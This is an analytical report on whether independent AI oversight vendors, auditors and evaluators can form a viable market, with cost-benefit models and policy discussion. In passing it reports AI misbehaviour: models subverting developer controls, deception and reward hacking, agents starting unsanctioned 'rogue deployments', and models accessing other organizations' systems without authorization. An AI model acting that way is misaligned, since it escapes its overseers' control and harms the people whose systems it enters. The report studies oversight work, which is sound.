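# Can AI alignment and oversight become a viable market for independent vendors?

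## What vendors sell, and what a viable independent market would mean

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Oversight is how people check what an AI system does and stop or correct it. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, and they do much of this work themselves. A young industry of outside firms and nonprofits also tests models, monitors them in use, examines their internal workings or checks developers' claims. Some of these organizations charge for their work, while others rely on donations.

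The size of the market depends on what one counts. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* puts the British market for AI assurance at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Assurance means evidence from evaluations or audits that someone other than the developer can rely on. The British figures seem to cover assurance for all kinds of AI, so they give little idea of what a firm could earn from testing frontier models. In early December 2026, the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Demand of that kind might keep independent firms in business without making any AI system safer, so whether the market is viable and whether it improves safety are separate questions.

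### Four products

Alignment tooling is software that helps developers find, understand or correct unwanted model behaviour. Goodfire, a startup, sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data openly, reported that Goodfire had used its materials to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test targeted fixes that kept the wider gains in capability. A developer that buys such a tool gets a diagnosis and, if the fix works, a different model. Goodfire also offers versions of its product for the life sciences and robotics, so it may come to depend partly on income from customers who have no interest in alignment.

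An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research, a testing group, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They are to examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The arrangement gives OpenAI an outside judgement on these points and the public two reports.

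Monitoring means checking an AI system's actions while it is in use, in order to flag or block harmful ones. The same group sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher blocks risky actions before they run and gives the customer's security team a record.

In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to verify a company's claims and practices. The nonprofit lab Transluce has agreed to a pilot with OpenAI that fits this description, although Transluce calls it an assessment. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). The pilot will produce a public report and an unredacted version for a safety committee of the OpenAI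 Foundation's board.

A buyer who asks for "an AI audit" in 2026 has specified very little, because audits vary widely in the assurance they provide. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort them into four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lowest level and can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

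Trade surveys define the market more broadly. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, groups vendors under policy and compliance, technical assessments, auditing, and consulting. Firms that write AI policies or advise on regulation can succeed even if no one tests a model, so their revenue isn't evidence of a market for oversight.

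### Tools for the buyer, evidence for other people

Customers buy tooling and monitoring to change or guard an AI system they run. The customer is either a developer debugging a model in training or a deployer, an organization that uses AI built by others in its own work or products. Both want the product to find faults so they can fix or stop them.

Audits, and evaluations whose results are shared outside the developer, give other parties evidence about a system. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need this evidence. The developer usually has to arrange the work because it holds the models and the documents, and it would often prefer a favorable result. So the party that gives the assessor access, and in many commercial arrangements also pays, is different from the party that relies on the findings.

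One test can serve both purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments may give its members confirmation of their safety claims, a check by independent methods, and expertise they lack. Confirmation is most valuable when outsiders see the result, while the expertise is useful even if nobody outside does. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote a private report for each of four developers and then a public one about all of them.

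Companies' labels can hide the difference between an audit and contract work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that looked a lot like contract work. Such work may well be valuable. But it gives an insurer or a regulator less to go on than an audit would, though Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns.

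### Independent in what respect

An independent vendor, in the basic sense, is one not owned or controlled by the company whose AI it tests, watches or helps to correct. Ownership is the easiest aspect of independence to check, but the least informative. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic has backed Goodfire. Goodfire still meets the basic definition because backing is not control, even though its staff examine the internals of models built by Anthropic's main rival.

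Financial independence is harder to achieve than independent ownership. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to please that developer, whoever owns the firm. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, expects that a paid assessor will always look less than impartial, so he wants accreditors to oversee the assessors. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, considers pure independence nearly impossible at present. Some nonprofits avoid fees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations even from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the developers.

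Developers can also influence assessors, even unpaid ones, by controlling what they may see and publish. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come on site, decides on each request for further access, may ask for redactions of non-public information, and bars Transluce from publishing results about unreleased models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion on its main questions. METR's risk report describes the same pressure. Because METR's work relies on good relations with the companies, it let any participant leave the exercise silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it thought was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

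These arrangements also show that assessors can negotiate some independence. METR's agreements did not give the companies the right to approve its public report, although earlier agreements had for certain evaluations, and Transluce and Apollo Research are both allowed to tell readers how restrictions affected their work. Access can be more or less independent, and its independence matters most when the vendor is providing evidence. A developer that restricts what its tooling supplier can see gets a worse tool and bears much of the loss itself, but when it restricts an auditor, the loss falls on the people relying on the audit, who may not know how large it is.

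### Two senses of "viable"

"Viable" can mean that vendors cover their costs through sales to developers, deployers and governments, without donations or grants. Neither venture capital nor a takeover bid shows whether a vendor can do this. Venture investors are betting on future sales. An offer of $5 billion for Goodfire would suggest that a developer badly wanted its people and methods, but it wouldn't show whether ordinary customers could support the firm.

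Evaluators currently fall back on donations, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and insufficient. The plan would have frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments. This money would fall somewhere between a sale and a levy, and would count as commercial income to the extent that assessors had to earn it by doing the work. The fund would make assessors less dependent on any single developer, but no less dependent on developers as a group.

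"Viable" can also mean that the market makes harm from AI less likely or less severe than it would be without the vendors. That depends on what developers and deployers would otherwise have done, which might be the same work in-house or nothing at all. A vendor that replaces an equally competent internal team earns money but does little to reduce risk unless outsiders gain evidence they can use.

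### Five conditions

A market that is viable in both senses has to meet five conditions.

1. Someone has reason to pay.
2. They buy rather than build.
3. They can tell good products from bad.
4. The vendor can report bad news and survive.
5. The product lowers risk.

The first two can be enough for profit. For example, a developer that has promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month has a reason to pay and cannot meet the promise with its own staff. A vendor could profit from that sale even if its audit were poor.

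Protection needs the other three. The third is difficult because much of what these vendors sell is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. When a monitor raises no alarm, the agent may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing its misbehavior. Similarly, a model may pass an evaluation because it is safe or because the test was weak. If buyers cannot tell the difference, the careful vendor, whose work costs more, loses the contract to the careless one. Brundage and colleagues make this argument about developers. Without audits, cautious developers have higher safety costs, while others make similar claims and spend less. The argument applies equally to auditors.

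The fourth condition affects sellers of evidence most, because they can lose their next engagement or future access if they report an unwelcome finding. Sellers of tools face a milder version of this problem when they have to tell a customer how many harmful actions their monitor let through.

The fifth condition does not follow from the third, because buyers who can recognize a good product will look mainly for one that reduces the risks to themselves. A company that deploys a coding agent wants it not to delete the company's database. It gives much less weight to harm to strangers, or to a loss of control over AI that affects everybody, so a product can be excellent by the buyer's standard while doing nothing about either. Even an accurate and honest finding lowers risk only if someone with the power to delay a release or change the model acts on it.

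### Four hard cases

The first case is a hypothetical vendor that profits from selling worthless certificates. Such a vendor could exist today. Shea Brown, who founded the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and Fathom adds that the credentials now on offer often prove very little. The vendor has no developer among its owners, meets the first two conditions and covers its costs, so it is commercially viable. It fails the third and fifth conditions, and the fourth is never tested because the vendor never has bad news to report. Its certificates may do harm if a deployer that holds one takes a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance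 and would gain if buyers insisted on accreditation, which is a reason for some caution about the source but not for dismissing the question.

METR, by contrast, is a donor-funded evaluator that charges developers nothing. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, counts both fee-charging firms and independent researchers as assurance providers, and METR's work is plainly assurance. Its risk report concluded that AI agents inside the four participating companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Outsiders could hardly have established that from public information. Such work may lower risk, but it is not evidence that a market can pay for itself. METR's one commercial line, a contract with the European AI Office, provides a small part of its income. Free evaluations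 might make it harder for firms to charge for similar ones, although buyers might also learn from them what to ask for. The rest of this report therefore counts METR as part of the supply of oversight but not as a viable vendor.

A vendor's largest customer may also buy the vendor. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in 2026, and its reported interest in Goodfire could have led to another purchase, but Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A sale benefits the vendor's founders and investors, and the prospect of one may draw money into the field. But it also removes a firm from the independent market and may deprive rival developers of a supplier. The effect on risk depends on the product. An interpretability tool can still find faults in the new owner's models, perhaps with better access than before, but an audit firm's reports on its new owner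 no longer count as assurance once the sale closes, however good its staff.

The last case is the government testing institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before some recent model releases, and the developers then fixed them. This is unusually direct evidence of testing that led to a change in the product. No developer owns either institute, but taxpayers fund them and they are not vendors. Their success therefore shows that outside testing can lower risk, but not whether a private firm could support itself by doing it. Governments can still help such firms by buying their services, as the European AI Office does from METR, and by making quality easier to judge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.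 It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors as well because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility to keep standards high.

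## Who loses money when AI goes wrong, and what they would pay to prevent it

An oversight product is worth at most, to its buyer, the amount by which it lowers the probability of a loss, multiplied by the part of that loss the buyer would bear. Harm to other people counts only if it costs the buyer money, for example through lawsuits or lost sales. This section covers customers who buy on that basis, and the next covers those who buy because of laws, public commitments or insurers.

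The calculation leaves out that a company may buy a monitor so that it can give AI agents work it would otherwise have kept from them. The profit from that work raises the price the company will pay for the monitor, but the work also adds risk. If a company halves the risk of each task and triples the number of tasks, its total risk rises by half.

### What a fall in risk is worth

Consider an illustrative deployer whose AI agents have a 4% chance each year of causing it a $20 million loss. Its expected loss is $800,000 a year. If monitoring halves the chance, the expected loss falls by $400,000, so the monitoring is worth at most $400,000 a year. The price of the software has to fit under that figure, along with the wages of the people who answer its alarms and the cost of the harmless actions it blocks. (A company that a $20 million loss would cripple might pay somewhat more than the average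 loss it avoids.)

The same reasoning can set a whole security budget. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the best-known model of this kind in 2002, for cybersecurity. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, explain it with four quantities. The present probability of a breach is v, the loss from a breach is L, and the extra spending on security is z. S(z, v) is the probability of a breach that remains after the spending. The company chooses z to make its expected net benefit as large as possible:

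(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss.

In the model, each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives the two families of functions for which Gordon and Loeb solved the problem: v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. For both, the best z stays below vL/e, so the company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. The limit is often lower. With β = 1, for example, the best z is (√(αvL) − 1)/α, which never exceeds a quarter of vL.

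For the illustrative deployer, 37% of the expected loss is about $294,000 a year. That would have to cover all its protection against this loss, and the best amount could be far less. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou give the example of a hypothetical manufacturer that buys security in units of $1 million. It spends $4 million, under 7% of the expected loss, to protect a $100 million data set with a 60% chance of a breach. It spends less on an equally valuable data set with an 80% chance, because they assume that the worst weaknesses are the cheapest to reduce. So the companies with the riskiest AI systems are not necessarily the best customers.

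Monitoring could be worth $400,000, above the model's ceiling of $294,000, because the model assumes a company can buy security a dollar at a time and stop once another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. A monitor sold as a single package doesn't offer that choice. If nothing cheaper is available, it makes sense to pay up to half of the expected loss to halve the risk.

The 37% limit can fail even when spending is continuous. Willemson constructed functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but put the optimal spending close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if the second derivative need not be continuous. These examples start from threats that a finite sum can remove completely. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) cites later proofs that the limit holds whenever S is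 log-convex in z, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before. A monitor that attackers can easily avoid until it covers every agent would break this condition.

Ebel and Mitra also add an attacker whose spending depends on what a breach would bring in. In their model, the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends, and a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can make the best amount to spend jump. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that the original model is also limited by treating its parameters as constants. That is a poor fit for AI because a deployer's risk can change whenever its supplier releases a new AI model.

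All this makes 37% a poor forecast of what companies will spend on AI oversight. Which losses to count in L matters more. In an extension that Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe, society's loss is the company's own loss plus everyone else's. The socially best level of spending depends on that total, but a company left to itself considers only its own loss.

### When the harm is larger than the company

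Preventing harm could be worth far more to society than to a frontier developer. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and can lose at most $200 billion, everything it has. A product that halves the chance prevents $500 million of expected harm (0.05% of $1 trillion) but saves the developer only $100 million in expected losses (0.05% of $200 billion). If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the product would be worth $5 billion to society but still $100 million to the developer.

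The standard analysis of this gap is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might invest too little in the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. In Shavell's model of strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays for it, a party takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and takes more care as its assets rise above that level.

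The developer's $100 million is still a lot of money for a vendor, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't rule out a profitable market. But it suggests that developers will buy too little, and that the shortfall will be largest for the worst accidents.

Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a party that took due care owes nothing. The illustrative developer's expected liability is $200 million (0.1% of $200 billion). If a court would accept buying a certain audit as due care, the audit would remove all of that liability instead of half, so it would be worth up to $200 million to the developer even if it did nothing to reduce the risk. Real courts are less predictable, but developers would plausibly have an incentive to buy whatever counts as due care.

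Limited assets are only one reason developers spend too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives others: the race for market share is intense, safety research has high upfront costs and also benefits rivals, a serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of all, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout argues that specialized insurance could correct some of this, but works for an AI insurer, so the claim calls for some caution. The paper also finds that insurers have less to correct where accidents are small or hurt a company's own customers, because market pressure already encourages care there. Ordinary commerce should therefore handle the $20 million deployer example much better than the $1 trillion developer example.

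*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes Weil's proposal to give developers more to lose before a catastrophe happens by having courts add punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. The paper objects that this would require a major change in tort law and send developers a noisy signal, and that developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. It favors a government scheme that charges developers according to their risk, although governments couldn't pay damages for an existential catastrophe either.

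### Deployers

Deployers buy tools that find the AI agents their staff use, watch what the agents do and block risky actions. Vendors aim these products at security teams, so the money seems to come mainly from security budgets. Among firms with at least $10 billion in revenue, 65% have someone leading AI security but only 18% have made it a dedicated role, according to research cited in *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). Agent monitoring therefore probably has to compete for funding with the security team's other needs.

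Any organization that lets agents act in its systems is a potential buyer, so there must be many thousands of them. Far fewer sales are documented. Vero says several Fortune 500 companies use its software. Mint Security says its customers include banks, retailers, healthcare groups and technology companies, but it named none of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script*). Both statements came with funding announcements, when startups have a strong incentive to make demand look high, and neither article gives a revenue figure.

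*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, found that demand for AI assurance was most developed in sectors already sensitive to risk. Specialized vendors sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, and most buyers wanted to protect their reputations. In the ministry's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The least familiar methods included some of those closest to frontier safety work, though familiarity has probably grown since then.

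Investors expect much more demand than the customer lists show. Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026, Straiker $64 million in June, Bay $50 million in November and Pluto Security $42 million in October. Mint raised $35 million, Vero $11 million and Rival $10 million. Raindrop, another agent-monitoring company, raised $35 million (Metinko, 2026, *Raindrop raises $35M to monitor agents*). These eight rounds total $372 million in about half a year.

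If every customer resembled the illustrative deployer and paid half of what monitoring was worth to it, or $200,000 a year, the eight companies would need 1,860 customers between them for one year's revenue to match the money raised. Enough companies use agents to make that quite possible, but the public evidence doesn't show that the eight are close to that number. Rival may find it easier to win hesitant buyers, since it charges only when its security agents succeed.

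### Frontier developers

Frontier developers buy evaluations, outside assessments, and tools for finding and correcting faults in their models, presumably from research and safety budgets. DSIT says only a "handful" of companies are building the most powerful systems, and six have joined the White House's plan for outside auditors. If each of the six valued outside oversight at the illustrative $100 million a year, this part of the market could be worth up to $600 million annually, minus whatever the developers did in-house. A vendor that earned its income equally from all six would lose a sixth of it if one left.

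Actual spending on oversight is hard to see. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers sign custom contracts with outside assessors, and the terms are rarely public. A developer can also use outside oversight heavily while paying little for it. The embedded assessments at OpenAI are among the best-documented engagements of 2026, and two of the four assessors, METR and Transluce, charge nothing for them.

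Tooling may bring in more revenue because developers benefit from it even when they face no liability. If a tool shows why a training run produced a model that flatters its users, for example, the developer can fix the model and sell a better product. The calculation above therefore understates what developers might pay for tools like Goodfire's. It should be closer for evaluations of rare catastrophes, where a better product accounts for less of the return.

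### Governments

In principle, governments are the natural buyers of the protection that developers undervalue. In the illustration, halving the chance of disaster is worth $400 million more to society than to the developer, so a government that counted the whole loss would have reason to pay for the difference. But most recorded government purchases are tests of AI systems that public bodies use themselves.

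*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of British buyer, based on 15 interviews with officials and vendors. The national security agencies adopted AI when there was hardly an outside market for assurance, and built their own teams. They still use outside tools only for some specialized tasks. The armed forces lack enough skilled staff, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical" to them. Police forces hired the National Physical Laboratory, a public body, to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

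These departments and forces pay from their own budgets, and public contracts for testing can be very large. The defense company QinetiQ tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a contract the ministry valued at £1.5 billion in 2025. But the contract covers military equipment in general, and it isn't clear how much of the work involves AI. Karner and colleagues also found obstacles for newer vendors, including slow procurement and a shortage of long-term funding. Police work is sensitive, so forces cannot describe their needs to the whole market and tend to return to the same few vetted suppliers.

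Dozens of public bodies in Britain might want tests of their own AI systems, but far fewer governments commission evaluations of frontier models. The European AI Office's contract with METR is one documented case.

Governments also compete with vendors. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, gives away Bailo, its software for storing AI models and reviewing the records that describe them. In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a new center at the National Physical Laboratory that will help develop tools for finding and reducing AI risks, according to *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026). The laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute also lead the measurement work in a national consortium on AI assurance, as techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* explains. Free public tests may undercut vendors, but if public laboratories develop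 reliable measurement methods, private firms can use them without paying for the research.

Direct support for vendors is modest. The UK government announced a fund for new assurance methods in September 2025, and OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts it at £11 million. Horton calls the new center a central pillar of that fund. If the center's £10.5 million comes out of the fund, about £500,000 remains for everyone else. Otherwise, the fund could support several small firms for a year or two.

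### Investors

Investors in AI companies could buy audits as part of their checks before investing, and pay for them as a deal cost. There are many such investors, but only those with large stakes have much reason to pay. Suppose an investor holds $1 billion of the illustrative developer, which is 0.5% of it. Halving the 0.1% chance of losing everything is worth $500,000 to this investor and $100 million to all the owners together. This is the same $100 million that the developer's own calculation gave, because the developer would be spending its owners' money, so the two amounts should not be added together.

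Investors also have a reason to wait for each other to pay for an audit, since one investor's audit protects the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose that investors also help pay for independent checks on auditors. There is little public sign that investors were paying for audits or such checks in 2026, though they may have been buying audits without disclosing it, since what investors learn before a deal is usually confidential.

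### Why market-size estimates disagree

The British figure of £1.01 billion for 2024 comes from a mainly supply-side study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for DSIT. Frontier identified the 524 firms, with about 12,572 employees, and estimated their gross value added, which is the value of what they produce minus the cost of what they buy from others. It left out universities and nonprofits. DSIT combined the result with its survey, 30 interviews with business leaders and focus groups with the public.

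Many of these firms are not independent vendors in the sense used here. DSIT counts 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI and built assurance in-house. The other 84 specialize in assurance and account for £0.36 billion of the total. Even these specialists sell a good deal of advice and training alongside technical tests. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the gross value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion. Assurance would amount to about a twelfth of that, which seems high for an industry of mostly small firms. The two studies may define their sectors differently, and the inclusion of AI developers in the assurance count probably explains part of the high share.

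The forecasts are less certain. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion for 2035, assuming growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, roughly 18% a year. The government's 2025 update kept the £1.01 billion starting point but raised the potential to £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption come down. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The update also reports that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so they might not get most of the growth.

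The study also estimated that possible demand exceeds the market's turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. Frontier Economics attributes the gap partly to buyers' lack of information and partly to positive externalities, meaning benefits to people other than the buyer. These externalities are a milder version of the problem with the developer's $1 trillion accident.

Karner and colleagues quote a much larger forecast of $276 billion for the global market in AI assurance technologies by 2030. That is more than the $184 billion that DSIT cites as a possible size for the whole global AI industry in 2024. The forecast and the British estimate can both be reasonable only because they measure different things. The forecast covers technology sold worldwide in a future year and is based on AI spreading fast, while the British estimate covers value added by firms in one country in a past year.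 A firm's revenue is also larger than its value added. The British AI sector's revenue was £23.9 billion in 2024, about twice its value added.

Estimates also differ in whether they count work done in-house. If a bank's own staff test its AI, their work may count as assurance activity but would not count as vendor sales. Broad definitions can also include compliance software and general consulting. Vendors that evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities sell to a few developers and public institutes, and none of these estimates shows those buyers' spending separately.

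## Customers created by laws, public commitments and insurance

A company that considers only its own losses values an oversight product by how much of those losses it prevents. An outside requirement gives the company a second reason to buy, because without the product it could be fined, lose a contract, be refused insurance or visibly break a promise. Buying the product avoids these consequences whether or not the product works.

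For the illustrative deployer, halving a 4% chance of a $20 million loss is again worth $400,000 a year. Suppose a careful audit would halve the risk but costs $900,000, while a superficial audit costs $200,000 and doesn't reduce the risk. The deployer would buy neither. Now suppose a new law requires a yearly audit, and a company without one has a 20% chance of a $5 million fine. Either audit saves $1 million in expected fines. Compared with having no audit, the careful one leaves the deployer $500,000 better off and the superficial one $800,000 better off. The law therefore leads the deployer to buy an audit, but it chooses the superficial one. If the regulator accepted only careful audits, the deployer would buy a careful one.

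The wording of a requirement largely decides what companies buy, because it can settle who may do the work, what they must examine, how often, and who sees the result. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues from the seller's side that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones. The arithmetic supports that conclusion, though an auditor has an obvious interest in it.

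### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The White House's later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation the federal government's response to a run of AI safety failures. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization during testing.

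*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. They had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force.

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
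| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

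Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories still have some reason to comply, because the accord leaves open that the measures could become law, and ignoring the voluntary version would strengthen the case for a compulsory one. Reporters can also easily check whether each of the six well-known companies has hired an auditor, though they will find it much harder to check whether the auditor is any good.

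The accord does little to help them. Desai objects that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. Under the September text, the auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls sounds like a periodic review of procedures and evidence, which a large accounting firm might sell, while monitoring model safety sounds more like continuous testing, which is closer to what Apollo Research or METR does. A developer could probably meet the deadline with either service.

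The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A signed contract would therefore meet the December deadline, even if it left the scope to be decided later.

The results go to a committee of the developer's board, and none of the four commitments includes publishing them. A good committee could make the company act on a bad finding. But if the report stays inside the company, insurers, customers and regulators learn only that an audit took place.

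None of the six seems to have announced an auditor for the accord by early December. OpenAI may find it easiest to comply, because it already works with several outside assessors and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough to include them. But their current projects cover particular questions, such as how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, rather than the full set of controls.

The accord guarantees only about six contracts. If each were worth $5 million a year, they would bring in $30 million a year. That could support two or three specialized firms, but it is small compared with the British assurance market alone, which produced about £1 billion of value in 2024.

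### One company's promise

Seventeen days before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more demanding proposal. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei wanted frontier developers to slow down and to bring in outside evaluators to verify that they had. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

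This proposal specifies access and publication, which the accord leaves vague. A vendor that met its terms would sell evidence to outsiders as well as advice to the company. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that a company can usually rewrite its own promises.

A vendor that hires 30 people to serve a developer's voluntary program bears the cost if the developer ends the program, so it will tend to hire cautiously or charge more. A legal duty that lasted ten years would justify much more investment than a voluntary commitment of the same size that might last one.

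### Laws

A law that requires developers to hire an outside assessor guarantees sales for vendors. If the law only requires developers to publish how they manage risk, some may buy outside testing to avoid the embarrassment of reporting none, but others can comply without spending anything on a vendor.

The external evaluation clause in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified assessor. Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because a shortage of assessors could otherwise delay a model that nobody has particular reason to fear. But it also reduces demand when assessors are scarce, which leaves vendors with less money and less reason to train more staff. The effect depends on how hard a developer must search and who decides whether an assessor is qualified. Postponing the evaluation until an assessor is available, instead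 of waiving it, would give developers a reason to help increase the supply.

In the United States, a vendor also has to consider whether federal law will override the state requirements it relies on. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It was not in force when AGORA collected it in July. Depending on its final terms, such a framework could displace all or part of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as any state scheme for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check AI developers. A firm that built its business on one state's rules could then lose most of its customers at once. A federal duty to hire assessors would be a far better basis for a business, but the proposal also avoids creating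 new regulatory bodies, so it is unclear who would enforce such a duty.

States could also create demand without requiring verification, if their courts treated it as evidence of due care. That treatment could be worth up to $200 million to the example developer in the last section.

Congress has its own bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls it a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. Such records affect what a vendor can sell, because an auditor who arrives after an accident can examine only what the company happened to keep. A duty to keep records therefore makes every later audit more useful, and probably cheaper.

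### Public procurement

Governments can also require audits as a condition of buying AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with especially strong requirements for systems used in areas such as health and defense. They also want governments to insist that frontier developers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

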